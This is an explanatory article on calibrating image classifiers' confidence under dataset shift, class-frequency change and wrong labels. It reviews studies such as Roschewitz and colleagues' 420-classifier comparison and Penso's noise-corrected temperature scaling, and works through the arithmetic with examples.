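Experiments that blur images or mask objects change one thing at a time. When a hospital buys a new scanner or an ecologist moves a camera, the images' appearance, their subjects and the frequency of each class may all change together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested the usual methods for reducing overconfidence under such changes. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Each task has familiar test images, from the same source as the training set, and shifted test images, from a different source.

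| Task | Classes | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Living things and objects (Entity30) | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Tumour in tissue slides (CameLyon) | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals, with different staining |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection, from another hospital system |
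| Eye damage from diabetes, in retinal photographs | 5 | EyePACS collection (US) | Collections from France and India |
| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | One scanner model | Five other models, and another image type from the first |
| Wildlife camera pictures (iWildCam) | 182 | Known camera locations | New locations |
| Everyday things (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

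Of the 420 classifiers, 240 started from random weights and covered six architectures. The other 180 started from foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large general collections. The researchers fine-tuned these by continuing their training on each task's images. The foundation models included CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from unlabelled images) and, for the medical tasks, BioMedCLIP (which learned from medical images and their captions). Roschewitz and colleagues scored every classifier by expected calibration error (ECE) and by the Brier score over all classes, separately for familiar and shifted images.

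### Five training losses and several calibrators

Ordinary training uses the negative log-likelihood. The study compared it with four alternatives that discourage very high confidence.

Under label smoothing with $C$ classes and a strength of 0.05, the labelled class gets a target of $0.95 + 0.05/C$ and every other class gets $0.05/C$. With five classes, the targets are 0.96 and 0.01. Entropy regularisation keeps the targets unchanged and subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more spread out, so this term favours less confident predictions. Focal loss multiplies each image's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability on the labelled class. With $\gamma = 3$, an image at $p = 0.5$ keeps an eighth of its loss and one at $p = 0.9$ keeps a thousandth, so training does little to push confident predictions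 higher. The last alternative combines label smoothing with entropy regularisation.

Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strength of smoothing and regularisation for all eight tasks using only results on familiar images. A user could not tune these settings on shifted images before receiving them.

After training, they applied a calibrator, which adjusts the network's confidence. Temperature scaling was the simplest. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with a value from a fitted curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. A third, IROVaTS, fits a separate curve of this kind for each class. It can change the classifier's answer, and it tended to lower accuracy.

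Two methods aim specifically at shift and set a different temperature for each image. Density-aware calibration measures how far an image lies from known images inside the network's layers. The other comes from Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, and uses a quantity called energy:

$$F = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_C}\right)$$

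Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, whereas energy also depends on their size. The scores 2, 1 and 0 and the scores 7, 6 and 5 both give a confidence of 0.67, but the energies are −2.4 and −7.4. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of right answers and another to those of wrong answers. An image whose energy is typical of wrong answers gets a higher temperature, which lowers the classifier's confidence.

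To fit these curves, Kim and Kwon added images from an unrelated collection, such as close-up photographs of textures. The network was not trained on the classes in these images, so every label it gives them is wrong. They combined 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 of these extra images, and 12,500 ImageNet images with 3,500. On clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, one network had an average ECE of 5.9% with the energy method and 11.2% with temperature scaling. But temperature scaling was fitted without the extra images, so the gain could come from either the energy or the images.

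### Texture images improved every calibrator

Roschewitz and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving the other calibrators the same texture images and running the energy method without them. They set each texture image's target to $1/C$ for every class and fitted the temperature on the combined set.

Using texture images to fit the calibrators mattered more than the choice of calibration method. On all eight tasks, calibrators fitted with textures gave the best calibration on shifted images, by both ECE and Brier score. Plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent, and at least as good as the energy method. Across tasks and architectures, the difference between calibrators with and without textures was statistically significant, but the differences among those with textures were not. Density-aware calibration helped a lot on mammograms, made two calibrators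 worse on tissue slides and changed little on several other tasks.

The textures helped on X-rays and tissue slides as well as on animal photographs, although the photographs look much more like the textures. This makes sense because a single temperature cannot store what a texture looks like. The textures can only raise or lower it, and uniform targets raise it.

The two-class classifier that gives clean images a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right has a fitted temperature of 1.34. Adding one texture image, with a target of 0.50 for each class, for every ten clean images lowers the average target for the chosen class from 0.90 to (10 × 0.90 + 0.50)/11, or 0.86. If the classifier also gives the texture images a confidence of 0.95, the fitted temperature rises to 1.6. On blurred images, where raw confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 70%, scaled confidence then falls from 0.84 to 0.80,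 which reduces overconfidence from 0.14 to 0.10. On clean images, however, scaled confidence is now 0.86, below the accuracy of 0.90.

The same drawback appeared in the experiments, where calibrators with textures sometimes had a substantially higher ECE on familiar images. The study reports a trade-off between calibration on familiar images and calibration on shifted ones in five tasks: Living17, Entity30, tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the images in use will be shifted, and by how much.

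The best number of texture images varied between tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues settled on about 10% of the size of the calibration set, because for most calibrators and tasks no other share was better on both familiar and shifted images. They had seen the shifted results when they chose it, so 10% is a sensible starting value but may not be the best for a new task. They also did not compare textures with multiplying the fitted temperature by a constant, such as 1.2, although Li and Hoiem had already found that a temperature somewhat above the fitted one helps on unfamiliar images. Textures might still work better than a constant, since a network that is very confident about textures gets a larger correction.

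A higher temperature also does not help a person find the errors. Using one temperature for all images does not change how a two-class classifier ranks them by confidence, so someone who checks the 400 least confident answers will check the same 400 as before. If people instead check every answer below a fixed confidence threshold, a higher temperature puts more answers below it, so fewer errors get through but people have more images to check.

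### Training for lower confidence, and starting from a foundation model

Some users can't fit a calibrator, for example because they have no labelled images to spare. For these users, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best. Among networks trained from random weights without a calibrator, this combination had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was about half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent alone. The combination without a calibrator did not differ significantly from ordinary training followed by a calibrator with textures.

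Applying a calibrator removed nearly all of the difference between training losses, so there is little reason to use both. The combination probably helps much as the textures do, by lowering confidence everywhere. In the fine-tuned networks, it was best on shifted images in six tasks, but in three of those it worsened calibration on familiar images.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on shifted images than networks trained from random weights, whichever calibrator Roschewitz and colleagues used. The advantage was clearest in the Brier score, partly because the fine-tuned networks were also more accurate. Texture images still improved the fine-tuned networks' calibration. On six tasks, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted images.

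Model size does not explain the advantage of pretraining. Among networks trained from random weights, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer fine-tuned from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. This need not conflict with Minderer and colleagues' finding that the amount of pretraining made almost no difference, because the smallest amount they tested was 1.3 million images. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, on tasks where some training sets had fewer than 40,000 images.

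### Why ensemble members should be calibrated first

The study also built ensembles of three classifiers drawn at random from those already trained. Under every calibration strategy, the ensembles were better calibrated on shifted images than their members were on average. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

Users can fit a temperature for each ensemble member before averaging, or fit one temperature to the averaged probabilities. Fitting before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images on every task, but fitting afterwards gave a lower ECE on familiar images on five tasks.

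The order of temperature fitting and averaging affects the ensemble's confidence on shifted images. Each member gives the ensemble's answer at most the probability it gives its own top answer, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed its members' average confidence. If the members are calibrated, that average equals their average accuracy. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its average member, so on familiar images it must be underconfident. When accuracy drops on shifted images, this underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes the underconfidence, because it matches the ensemble's confidence to its accuracy on familiar images.

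Texture images helped single classifiers but often made ensembles worse. On retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, they raised the ensemble's ECE on shifted images and raised it even more on familiar ones, probably because averaging and textures both lower confidence, and together they lower it too far. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member, without textures.

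### Later results on the same remedies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on these findings, though none of them repeats the texture experiment on the eight tasks.

Some newer networks start out underconfident, and calibrating them can make their confidence less accurate on corrupted images. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was underconfident on ImageNet, with an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.016. But for EVA, another recent network, it raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest strengths of artificial corruption.

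Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on four biomedical collections: X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. This is consistent with the advantage of foundation models, which comes from comparing networks with and without pretraining. But a pretrained transformer may not be the best calibrated choice for a hospital's scans.

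Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested temperature scaling on the same move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, with two networks and two conditions, collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. All four fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence, so on the new hospital's images average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. ECE hardly changed (from 0.022 to 0.028 in one case and from 0.049 to 0.046 in another). The fit itself is more doubtful, because it used only 202 images, the same ones that Zhang and colleagues had used to choose the best version of each network. Still, the result shows how ECE can stay level while more errors pass a confidence threshold.

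Pretraining does not protect a network from every shift either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under added cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce one model's ECE under fairly heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with one based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

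Two newer methods may do better than textures. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses no out-of-distribution images, but reports a lower average ECE than a rival method that does. The comparison covers artificial corruptions of CIFAR-100, where the energy method had also looked better than it later did on natural shifts. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) changes the training instead, and reports the best calibration on both familiar and shifted images in a test that leaves out one style of picture at a time. If other groups confirm this, the trade-off between calibration on familiar images and on shifted ones applies to simple remedies, not to all methods.

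### When a class becomes rarer

Class frequencies changed in four of the eight tasks: chest X-rays, retinal photographs, wildlife pictures and DomainNet. In each of them, something else changed too. A change in class frequencies is the only kind of shift that can be corrected exactly, provided that the images within each class look the same as before, but none of the calibrators in the study corrects for it.

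By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ for an image $x$ is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by how likely the class is to produce that image. If only the first factor changes, from a training frequency $\pi_{\text{old}}(k)$ to a new one $\pi_{\text{new}}(k)$, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(k \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(k)}$$

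and dividing by the sum over classes makes the results add up to 1.

The earlier classifier had a calibrated confidence of 0.90 when half the images were positive. If only 5% are positive, the formula multiplies the 9 to 1 odds that a positive call is right by 0.05/0.95. This gives odds of 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 0.32, which matches the 32% counted earlier. For a negative call, the same correction raises the probability of being right from 0.90 to 0.994. No single temperature can make both corrections, because it changes the confidence of positive and negative calls in the same way.

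The correction can also change the classifier's answer, so a clinic that corrects its probabilities has to choose its cut-off again. An image at 0.32 is now below a cut-off of one half, which would label every image in this example negative. Accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but the classifier would miss every patient with the disease. The cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1 of 0.47, or about 0.24, and it still labels the image positive.

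This correction is also needed in many cases where disease rates have not changed. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that researchers often deliberately over-represent a rare class in the training data, which creates the same mismatch.

### Finding the new frequencies

The user needs to know how common each class is in the new setting. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) suggests taking these frequencies from medical records, epidemiological research or an estimate based on the unlabelled images. Its method then refits the calibrator on the old calibration set, weighting each image by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. In the example, positive images get a weight of 0.1 and negative images 1.9. The calibrator must include an offset for each class, since a temperature alone cannot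 make positives less likely and negatives more likely.

One estimate from unlabelled images uses only the share that the classifier calls positive. Let this share be $q$, and let the sensitivity and false-alarm rate measured on familiar images be $s$ and $f$. Then the estimated frequency is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

When 5% of the images are positive, the classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, calls 14% of all the images positive. The formula then gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 0.05.

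Another method starts with the training frequencies, averages the predicted probabilities over the new images, treats that average as the new frequency, corrects every probability and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.21, 0.12 and 0.09, and settles at 0.05. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found this older method very competitive with newer ones that require retraining, but only if the probabilities are calibrated first.

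Poor calibration can ruin the correction even when the new frequency is known. If the classifier outputs 0.99 when it should output 0.90, the corrected probability is 0.84 instead of 0.32, so an error of 9 percentage points grows to 52.

The correction also fails if the images within a class change, as they did in the four tasks above. Suppose that a new scanner doubles the false-alarm rate to 20% while 5% of patients have the disease. The classifier then calls 23.5% of images positive. The formula, which still assumes a false-alarm rate of 10%, estimates that 17% of patients have the disease and that a positive call has a 65% chance of being right. Only 19% of positive calls are actually right. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the guarantee for such estimates depends on the images within each class staying the same. A labelled random sample from the new site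 can confirm that they have, but unlabelled images alone cannot.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes two further limits of the correction. The correction needs the class frequencies of the training data, which the model's maker may not publish. It also only multiplies probabilities, so a class the classifier gives zero probability stays at zero, however common that class has become.

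### Wrong labels remain untested

Roschewitz and colleagues varied the images, the losses and the calibrators, but they took the recorded labels as correct. This assumption is doubtful for the chest X-ray task, because a program labelled the MIMIC-CXR images. Some of the calibration error measured on that task could therefore come from wrong labels rather than the change of hospital. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* reviews several earlier studies of shift, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, and notes that none examines a change in how people label the images.

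Wrong labels could change the advice about texture images, because both raise the fitted temperature. In the two-class example, random errors in 5% of the calibration labels would lower the measured accuracy on clean images from 90% to 86% and raise the fitted temperature about as much as the textures did. With both, confidence on clean images would fall to 0.83, while 90% of the answers would be right. A user whose calibration set has some wrong labels may therefore need fewer than 10% texture images, or none.

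## Medical images calibrated with wrong labels

Medical collections can contain far more than 5% wrong labels. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) lists several causes: images that are ambiguous even to specialists, disagreements between doctors about the same scan, and mistakes by programs that extract diagnoses from written radiology reports. The thesis measures how wrong calibration labels affect temperature scaling on chest X-rays, skin lesions and colon tissue. It also develops a correction that needs only the rate of wrong labels, not a set of correctly labelled images.

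Gagné and co-authors had already reported in 2018 that temperature scaling does not work properly when the calibration set is small or contains wrong labels. Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger introduced the correction, which they first published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024 as *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System*.

### How wrong labels lower the measured accuracy

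Suppose that a share $e$ of the calibration labels is wrong, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $k-1$ classes. Take the images in one confidence bin and let $A$ be the share of answers that are really right. A right answer matches the recorded label only if that label is correct, which happens with probability $1-e$. A wrong answer matches only if the label is also wrong and happens to name the same class, which has a probability of $e/(k-1)$. The accuracy that an analyst observes in the bin is therefore

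$$\tilde{A} = (1-e)A + \frac{e(1-A)}{k-1}$$

If a classifier sorts 1,000 skin photographs into seven classes with a confidence of 0.90 in each answer, and 900 answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those photographs. But if 20% of the labels are wrong, only 720 of the right answers match their labels. Of the 100 photographs it classifies wrongly, 20 also have wrong labels, and about three of those labels match the classifier's answer by chance. The observed accuracy is therefore 0.723, which makes the classifier look 18 percentage points overconfident.

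Temperature scaling then lowers the classifier's confidence even though it was not overconfident. If the other six classes share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of 1.45 lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.723. A hospital that accepts answers with confidence above 0.85 without review would now send all 1,000 photographs to a doctor, although 900 of the answers were right. This miscalibration adds to doctors' work but does not let extra errors through. It is easy to miss because the adjusted classifier looks perfectly calibrated on a test set with the same share of wrong labels.

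Subtracting the observed accuracy from the true one gives the size of the distortion:

$$A - \tilde{A} = e\,\frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

The distortion grows with accuracy, and it is zero for a classifier that guesses at random ($A = 1/k$). With seven classes and 20% noise, it is 8 percentage points in a bin with an accuracy of 0.50 and 18 in a bin with an accuracy of 0.90. Collecting more images with the same error rate does not reduce the distortion.

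### Correcting the accuracy of each bin

If $e$ is known, the equation can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\tilde{A} - e/(k-1)}{1 - e - e/(k-1)}$$

For the skin photographs this gives (0.723 − 0.033)/0.767, or 0.90. Penso builds a corrected form of temperature scaling on this formula.

1. Run the classifier on the calibration set, sort the images by confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
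2. In each bin, count the share of answers that match the recorded labels.
3. Correct that share with the formula, and set any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit.
4. Search for the temperature that brings the average confidence in the bins closest to the corrected accuracies.

The method requires estimating only the average effect of label errors in each bin, which is much easier than identifying which labels are wrong.

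Anyone who programs the method from the thesis should know that the printed algorithm misplaces the temperature. It divides each probability by $T$ and then takes the logarithm. When the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, $T$ cancels out and confidence never changes. The logarithm itself should be divided by $T$:

$$p_j(T) = \frac{e^{(\log p_j)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{(\log p_l)/T}}$$

This gives the same result as dividing the raw scores by $T$, which is how the thesis defines temperature scaling elsewhere.

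The correction also magnifies random error in the observed accuracy. In the example, it divides that error by 0.767, which makes it 1.3 times as large. At 40% noise, the error becomes 1.9 times as large. In Penso's tests on chest X-rays, the results varied less between random sets of wrong labels when the calibration set was larger.

### When some classes are confused more than others

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly over the classes. A doctor may miss a malignant lesion more often than label a harmless one malignant. The general method therefore uses a matrix $P$, whose entry $P(i,j)$ is the probability that an image whose true class is $i$ is labelled $j$.

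For each bin, let $M$ be the table of the classifier's answers (rows) against the true classes (columns), and $\tilde{M}$ the same table with the recorded labels. If the recorded label depends only on the true class, then $\tilde{M} = MP$. Multiplying by the inverse of $P$ recovers $M$, and the accuracy is the sum of the diagonal of $M$ (its trace):

$$\hat{A} = \text{Tr}(\tilde{M}P^{-1})$$

Suppose a calibration bin holds 100 lesions that a classifier has called benign or malignant with a confidence of 0.90. It calls 78 benign, of which 8 are actually malignant, and 22 malignant, of which 2 are actually benign, so 90 answers are right. The people who labelled the images recorded 30% of the malignant lesions as benign and made no other errors. On average, 5.6 of the 78 "benign" answers and 14 of the 22 "malignant" answers then have a malignant label. Accuracy measured against these labels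 is therefore 0.864, although the true accuracy is 0.90.

The matrix method undoes this by dividing both counts of malignant labels by 0.7, the share of malignant lesions that people labelled correctly. This recovers the 8 and the 20 malignant lesions, and so the accuracy of 0.90. The simpler formula uses the bin's overall error rate of 8.4%. Because it ignores which labels are wrong, it would give 0.94 and hide part of any overconfidence.

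Penso tried four patterns of label errors on chest X-rays: errors spread evenly, errors only between neighbouring classes in the list, errors that became rarer the further apart the classes were in the list, and a random pattern. In all four, the corrected method came close to temperature scaling on clean labels.

### Results with 20% of the calibration labels wrong

For the main comparison, Penso fine-tuned pretrained convolutional networks on the original labels of three collections. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 X-rays, which Penso sorted into 14 diseases and "no finding". HAM10000 has 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, and PathMNIST has 97,176 small images of colon tissue in nine. Penso then replaced 20% of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives ResNet-50's adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of images, averaged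 over three trained networks.

| Task | Accuracy | No adjustment | Temperature scaling, clean labels | Temperature scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| Skin lesions | 91.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Colon tissue | 86.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 13.0% | 2.4% |

Ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels gave worse calibration than no adjustment on all three tasks. The resulting miscalibration was about as large as the formula predicts. If the temperature matched average confidence exactly to the noisy accuracy, the networks would be underconfident by 12.7 points on chest X-rays, 17.9 on skin lesions and 16.8 on colon tissue. The colon prediction is further from the measured result than the other two, perhaps because a single temperature cannot match confidence to accuracy in every bin.

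The correction removed nearly all of this damage, but it was not always better than leaving the network alone. It helped a great deal on colon tissue, but on skin lesions the improvement from 3.5% to 3.0% was smaller than the variation between runs.

More flexible calibrators were no more robust to the noise. Matrix scaling gave an adaptive ECE of 12.2% on chest X-rays, 18.0% on skin lesions and 27.4% on colon tissue. When Penso varied the noise from 0% to 40%, the temperature from ordinary scaling rose roughly linearly, while the corrected method still worked well at high noise levels.

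The method was given the correct rate of wrong labels in these tests, but a moderately wrong rate still helps. In the example with seven classes and an observed accuracy of 0.723, assuming that 15% of labels are wrong instead of 20% gives a corrected accuracy of 0.85, and assuming 25% gives 0.96. These are 5 and 6 points from the true 0.90, while the uncorrected accuracy is 18 points off. In Penso's test on colon tissue, the method also beat ordinary scaling across a wide range of assumed rates around the true 20%.

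### Why wrong training labels harm confidence more than accuracy

Penso next gave the training set the same share of wrong labels as the calibration set. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.9% to 89.8% on skin lesions, from 85.3% to 84.5% on colon tissue and from 65.1% to 64.7% on chest X-rays.

These small losses do not show that ordinary training would do as well, because Penso used a training method designed for wrong labels. The method adds a layer to the network that holds an estimate of the confusion matrix $P$. During training, it passes the network's probabilities through this layer before comparing them with the recorded labels, so the network can learn the true classes while the layer accounts for the errors. The layer is removed after training, but its estimate of $P$ remains available for calibration. According to Penso, typical training methods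 usually tolerate less than 10% wrong labels.

Label noise can make a network's confidence unreliable while leaving its accuracy intact. Suppose a skin photograph clearly shows class 1 of seven, and 20% of such photographs have a random wrong label. In the training data, the right label then appears 80% of the time and each of the others about 3% of the time. Class 1 is still by far the most common label, so the network's answer is right, but the probability that best fits the labels is 0.80 instead of nearly 1. For a less clear photograph, with a true probability of 0.90 for class 1, the best-fitting value is 0.723, the same as in the calibration example.

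If an ordinary network learned these lower probabilities, it would be underconfident, and calibrating it with noisy labels would neither reveal nor correct this. Its confidence of 0.723 would match the accuracy of 0.723 measured against those labels, so the fitted temperature would be 1.

*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) derives the same effect for a simple linear classifier with two classes. If training labels are noisier than test labels, the classifier is underconfident, and if one class has more wrong labels than the other, the classifier is less confident on that class. But the result depends on when training stops. A large network can eventually memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, and further training then pushes its confidence towards 100%.

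*ProSelfLC* (2022) tracked this process on CIFAR-100 with deliberately corrupted training labels. Before the networks began to memorise wrong labels, their confidence was far below their accuracy. By the end of training, they were overconfident on the mislabelled training images and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones, and their calibration error on the test images was small. A user therefore can't tell from the noise rate alone whether a network will be under- or overconfident.

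Wrong labels can also reverse the direction of the calibration error without changing its size much. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an experiment on rows of data instead of images, the same wrong labels affected both the training and the fitted temperatures. With clean labels, average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy and ECE was 7.0%. With 10% wrong labels, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, yet ECE was 6.4%. Only the signed difference shows that the model had become underconfident. With 20% and 40% wrong labels, the shortfall grew to 12.3 and 24.3 points. The experiment ran each noise level once and cannot separate the effect of the training labels from that of the calibration labels.

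### Estimating the noise failed on unbalanced chest X-rays

Hospitals seldom know how unreliable their labels are. Penso therefore repeated the calibration with the confusion matrix that the training method had estimated. The table gives adaptive ECE with 20% of the training and calibration labels wrong. "Diseases only" excludes the "no finding" images, which make up more than 60% of the chest collection.

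| Task | No adjustment | Ordinary scaling | Corrected, true rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, all | 18.2% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Chest X-rays, diseases only | 21.3% | 10.5% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 19.1% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Colon tissue | 3.4% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

At this noise level, the correction with estimated rates beat ordinary scaling on every task, but on skin lesions it was worse than no adjustment.

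With fewer wrong labels, correction using the estimated rates did worse than ordinary scaling on the full chest collection. Its adaptive ECE was 12.8% against 5.9% at 5% noise, and 9.7% against 6.8% at 10% noise. The same formula gave 4.3% and 4.4% with the true rates, so the problem was in the estimates. Penso attributes it to the imbalance between classes, for which there is no reliable way to estimate the matrix of noise rates. On the diseases-only collection, which is more balanced, the estimated rates did better than ordinary scaling at every noise level.

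Class imbalance makes estimation hard because mislabelled images from a common class can outnumber the correctly labelled images of a rare one. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 X-rays show no disease and 100 show a particular rare disease. If 20% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other 14 classes, only 80 of the rare cases keep their label. About 86 X-rays with no disease and 56 of other diseases are wrongly given that label, so most images with the rare label don't show the disease.

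This does not explain why the estimated rates did worst when there was least noise. That would happen if the training method estimated a lot of noise even where there was little, because the correction would then overstate accuracy and leave the network overconfident. For an unbalanced collection with about 5% or 10% wrong labels, these results favour ordinary temperature scaling over a correction with estimated rates, though both were better than no adjustment.

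### When labelling errors depend on the image

Penso's wrong labels were all artificial, and the chance of each error depended only on the image's true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes more realistic cases, in which people mislabel images near the boundary between two classes more often, or some groups of images have more errors than others. Doctors, too, probably make more mistakes on ambiguous scans than on clear ones.

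Label errors that are more common on doubtful images break the correction even if the overall label error rate is exactly right. Suppose half the skin photographs are clear and half are doubtful, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.98 on the clear ones and 0.60 on the doubtful ones. Suppose also that 5% of the clear photographs and 35% of the doubtful ones are mislabelled, so the average label error rate is 20%.

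| Photographs | True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Corrected with a rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.17, cut to 1.00 |
| Doubtful | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

For the clear photographs, the corrected accuracy does not show the 2% of errors, and a hospital would be least likely to check the answers for these photographs. For the doubtful ones, the corrected accuracy is still 10 points too low. It makes sense to look at the corrected accuracies before cutting them off at 1, because an impossible value such as 1.17 is a useful warning. In a large bin, a value well above 1 suggests that the images have fewer wrong labels than assumed.

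The correction does more harm when people and the classifier make the same mistakes. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 photographs with a confidence of 0.90 and get 100 wrong. If people gave 50 of those 100 the same wrong label as the classifier and labelled everything else correctly, the observed accuracy would be 0.95, and the classifier would look underconfident. Correcting for the 5% noise rate would raise the accuracy to 1.00, twice as far from the true 0.90 as the observed accuracy. A dark mark that looks like melanoma to both a doctor and a network could cause errors of this kind.

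*LWCal* (2026) proposes instead to reduce the weight of calibration labels that the classifier's own score contradicts. On nine tabular-data tasks, this improved ECE considerably at moderate noise levels. But it would not help when the label and the classifier are wrong in the same way, because the label then keeps its full weight. It also risks discounting correct labels on images that the classifier gets wrong, although a variant falls back to a more cautious setting when contradictions are very common.

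A small set of checked labels avoids these assumptions. If the true accuracy is 0.90, accuracy measured on 200 correctly labelled images has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With seven classes, randomly mislabelling 2.4% of the images lowers the measured accuracy by the same amount, and mislabelling 20% lowers it by 18 points. A hospital with 5,000 labels of unknown quality may therefore do better to have specialists relabel 200 randomly chosen images and fit the temperature on those. Comparing the new labels with the old ones would also show whether label errors are more common on low-confidence images.

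### Several unreliable labels for each image

Sometimes no label is certain to be right, but several people have labelled each image. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use disagreements between the labellers to estimate how often each one is wrong. Their method covers yes-or-no questions, and they measure calibration error for the probability of "yes", not for the confidence in the top class.

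Let $a$ be the probability that a person answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and $b$ the probability that the person answers "yes" when the truth is "yes". Code each answer $L$ as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The corrected label is

$$U = \frac{L-a}{b-a}$$

For a person with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, a "yes" becomes 1.29 and a "no" becomes −0.14. Neither value makes sense for a single image, but over many images the values average to the true label. For true positives, 80% at 1.29 and 20% at −0.14 average to 1, and for true negatives the average is 0. The calibrator can therefore use these corrected values in place of true labels. When several people label an image, the method averages their corrected labels and gives more weight to the people whose values vary less.

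If three people with these rates make independent mistakes, their majority vote is still wrong on 10% of truly positive cases and 3% of truly negative ones.

To find $a$ and $b$ without knowing the true answers, the method needs labels from at least three people whose errors are independent among images with the same true answer. It starts with guessed error rates, uses them to calculate how likely each image is to be positive given all its labels, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities and repeats. If two people usually agree and a third often disagrees with them, the third gets higher estimated error rates. Two people can be enough if the images are also split into groups with low and high classifier scores and the share of images that are truly positive differs between the groups. One person's labels are generally not enough, because a high share of "yes" answers could mean many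 positives or many false alarms.

Hanada and Futami tested the method on real human errors in CIFAR-10N, which gives each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images three new labels from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers grouped the ten classes into animals and vehicles and used CLIP's probability of "animal" as the score. They fitted each calibrator either to the workers' average answers or to the corrected labels. They used the original CIFAR-10 labels only as a reference for testing.

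| Calibration of CLIP | ECE against reference labels | ECE against workers' answers | ECE estimated from corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13% | 2.83% | 2.44% |
| Bins fitted to workers' answers | 4.35% | 0.45% | 4.70% |
| Bins fitted to corrected labels | 0.47% | 4.29% | 0.48% |
| Temperature fitted to workers' answers | 5.77% | 2.33% | 6.08% |
| Temperature fitted to corrected labels | 0.56% | 4.71% | 0.42% |

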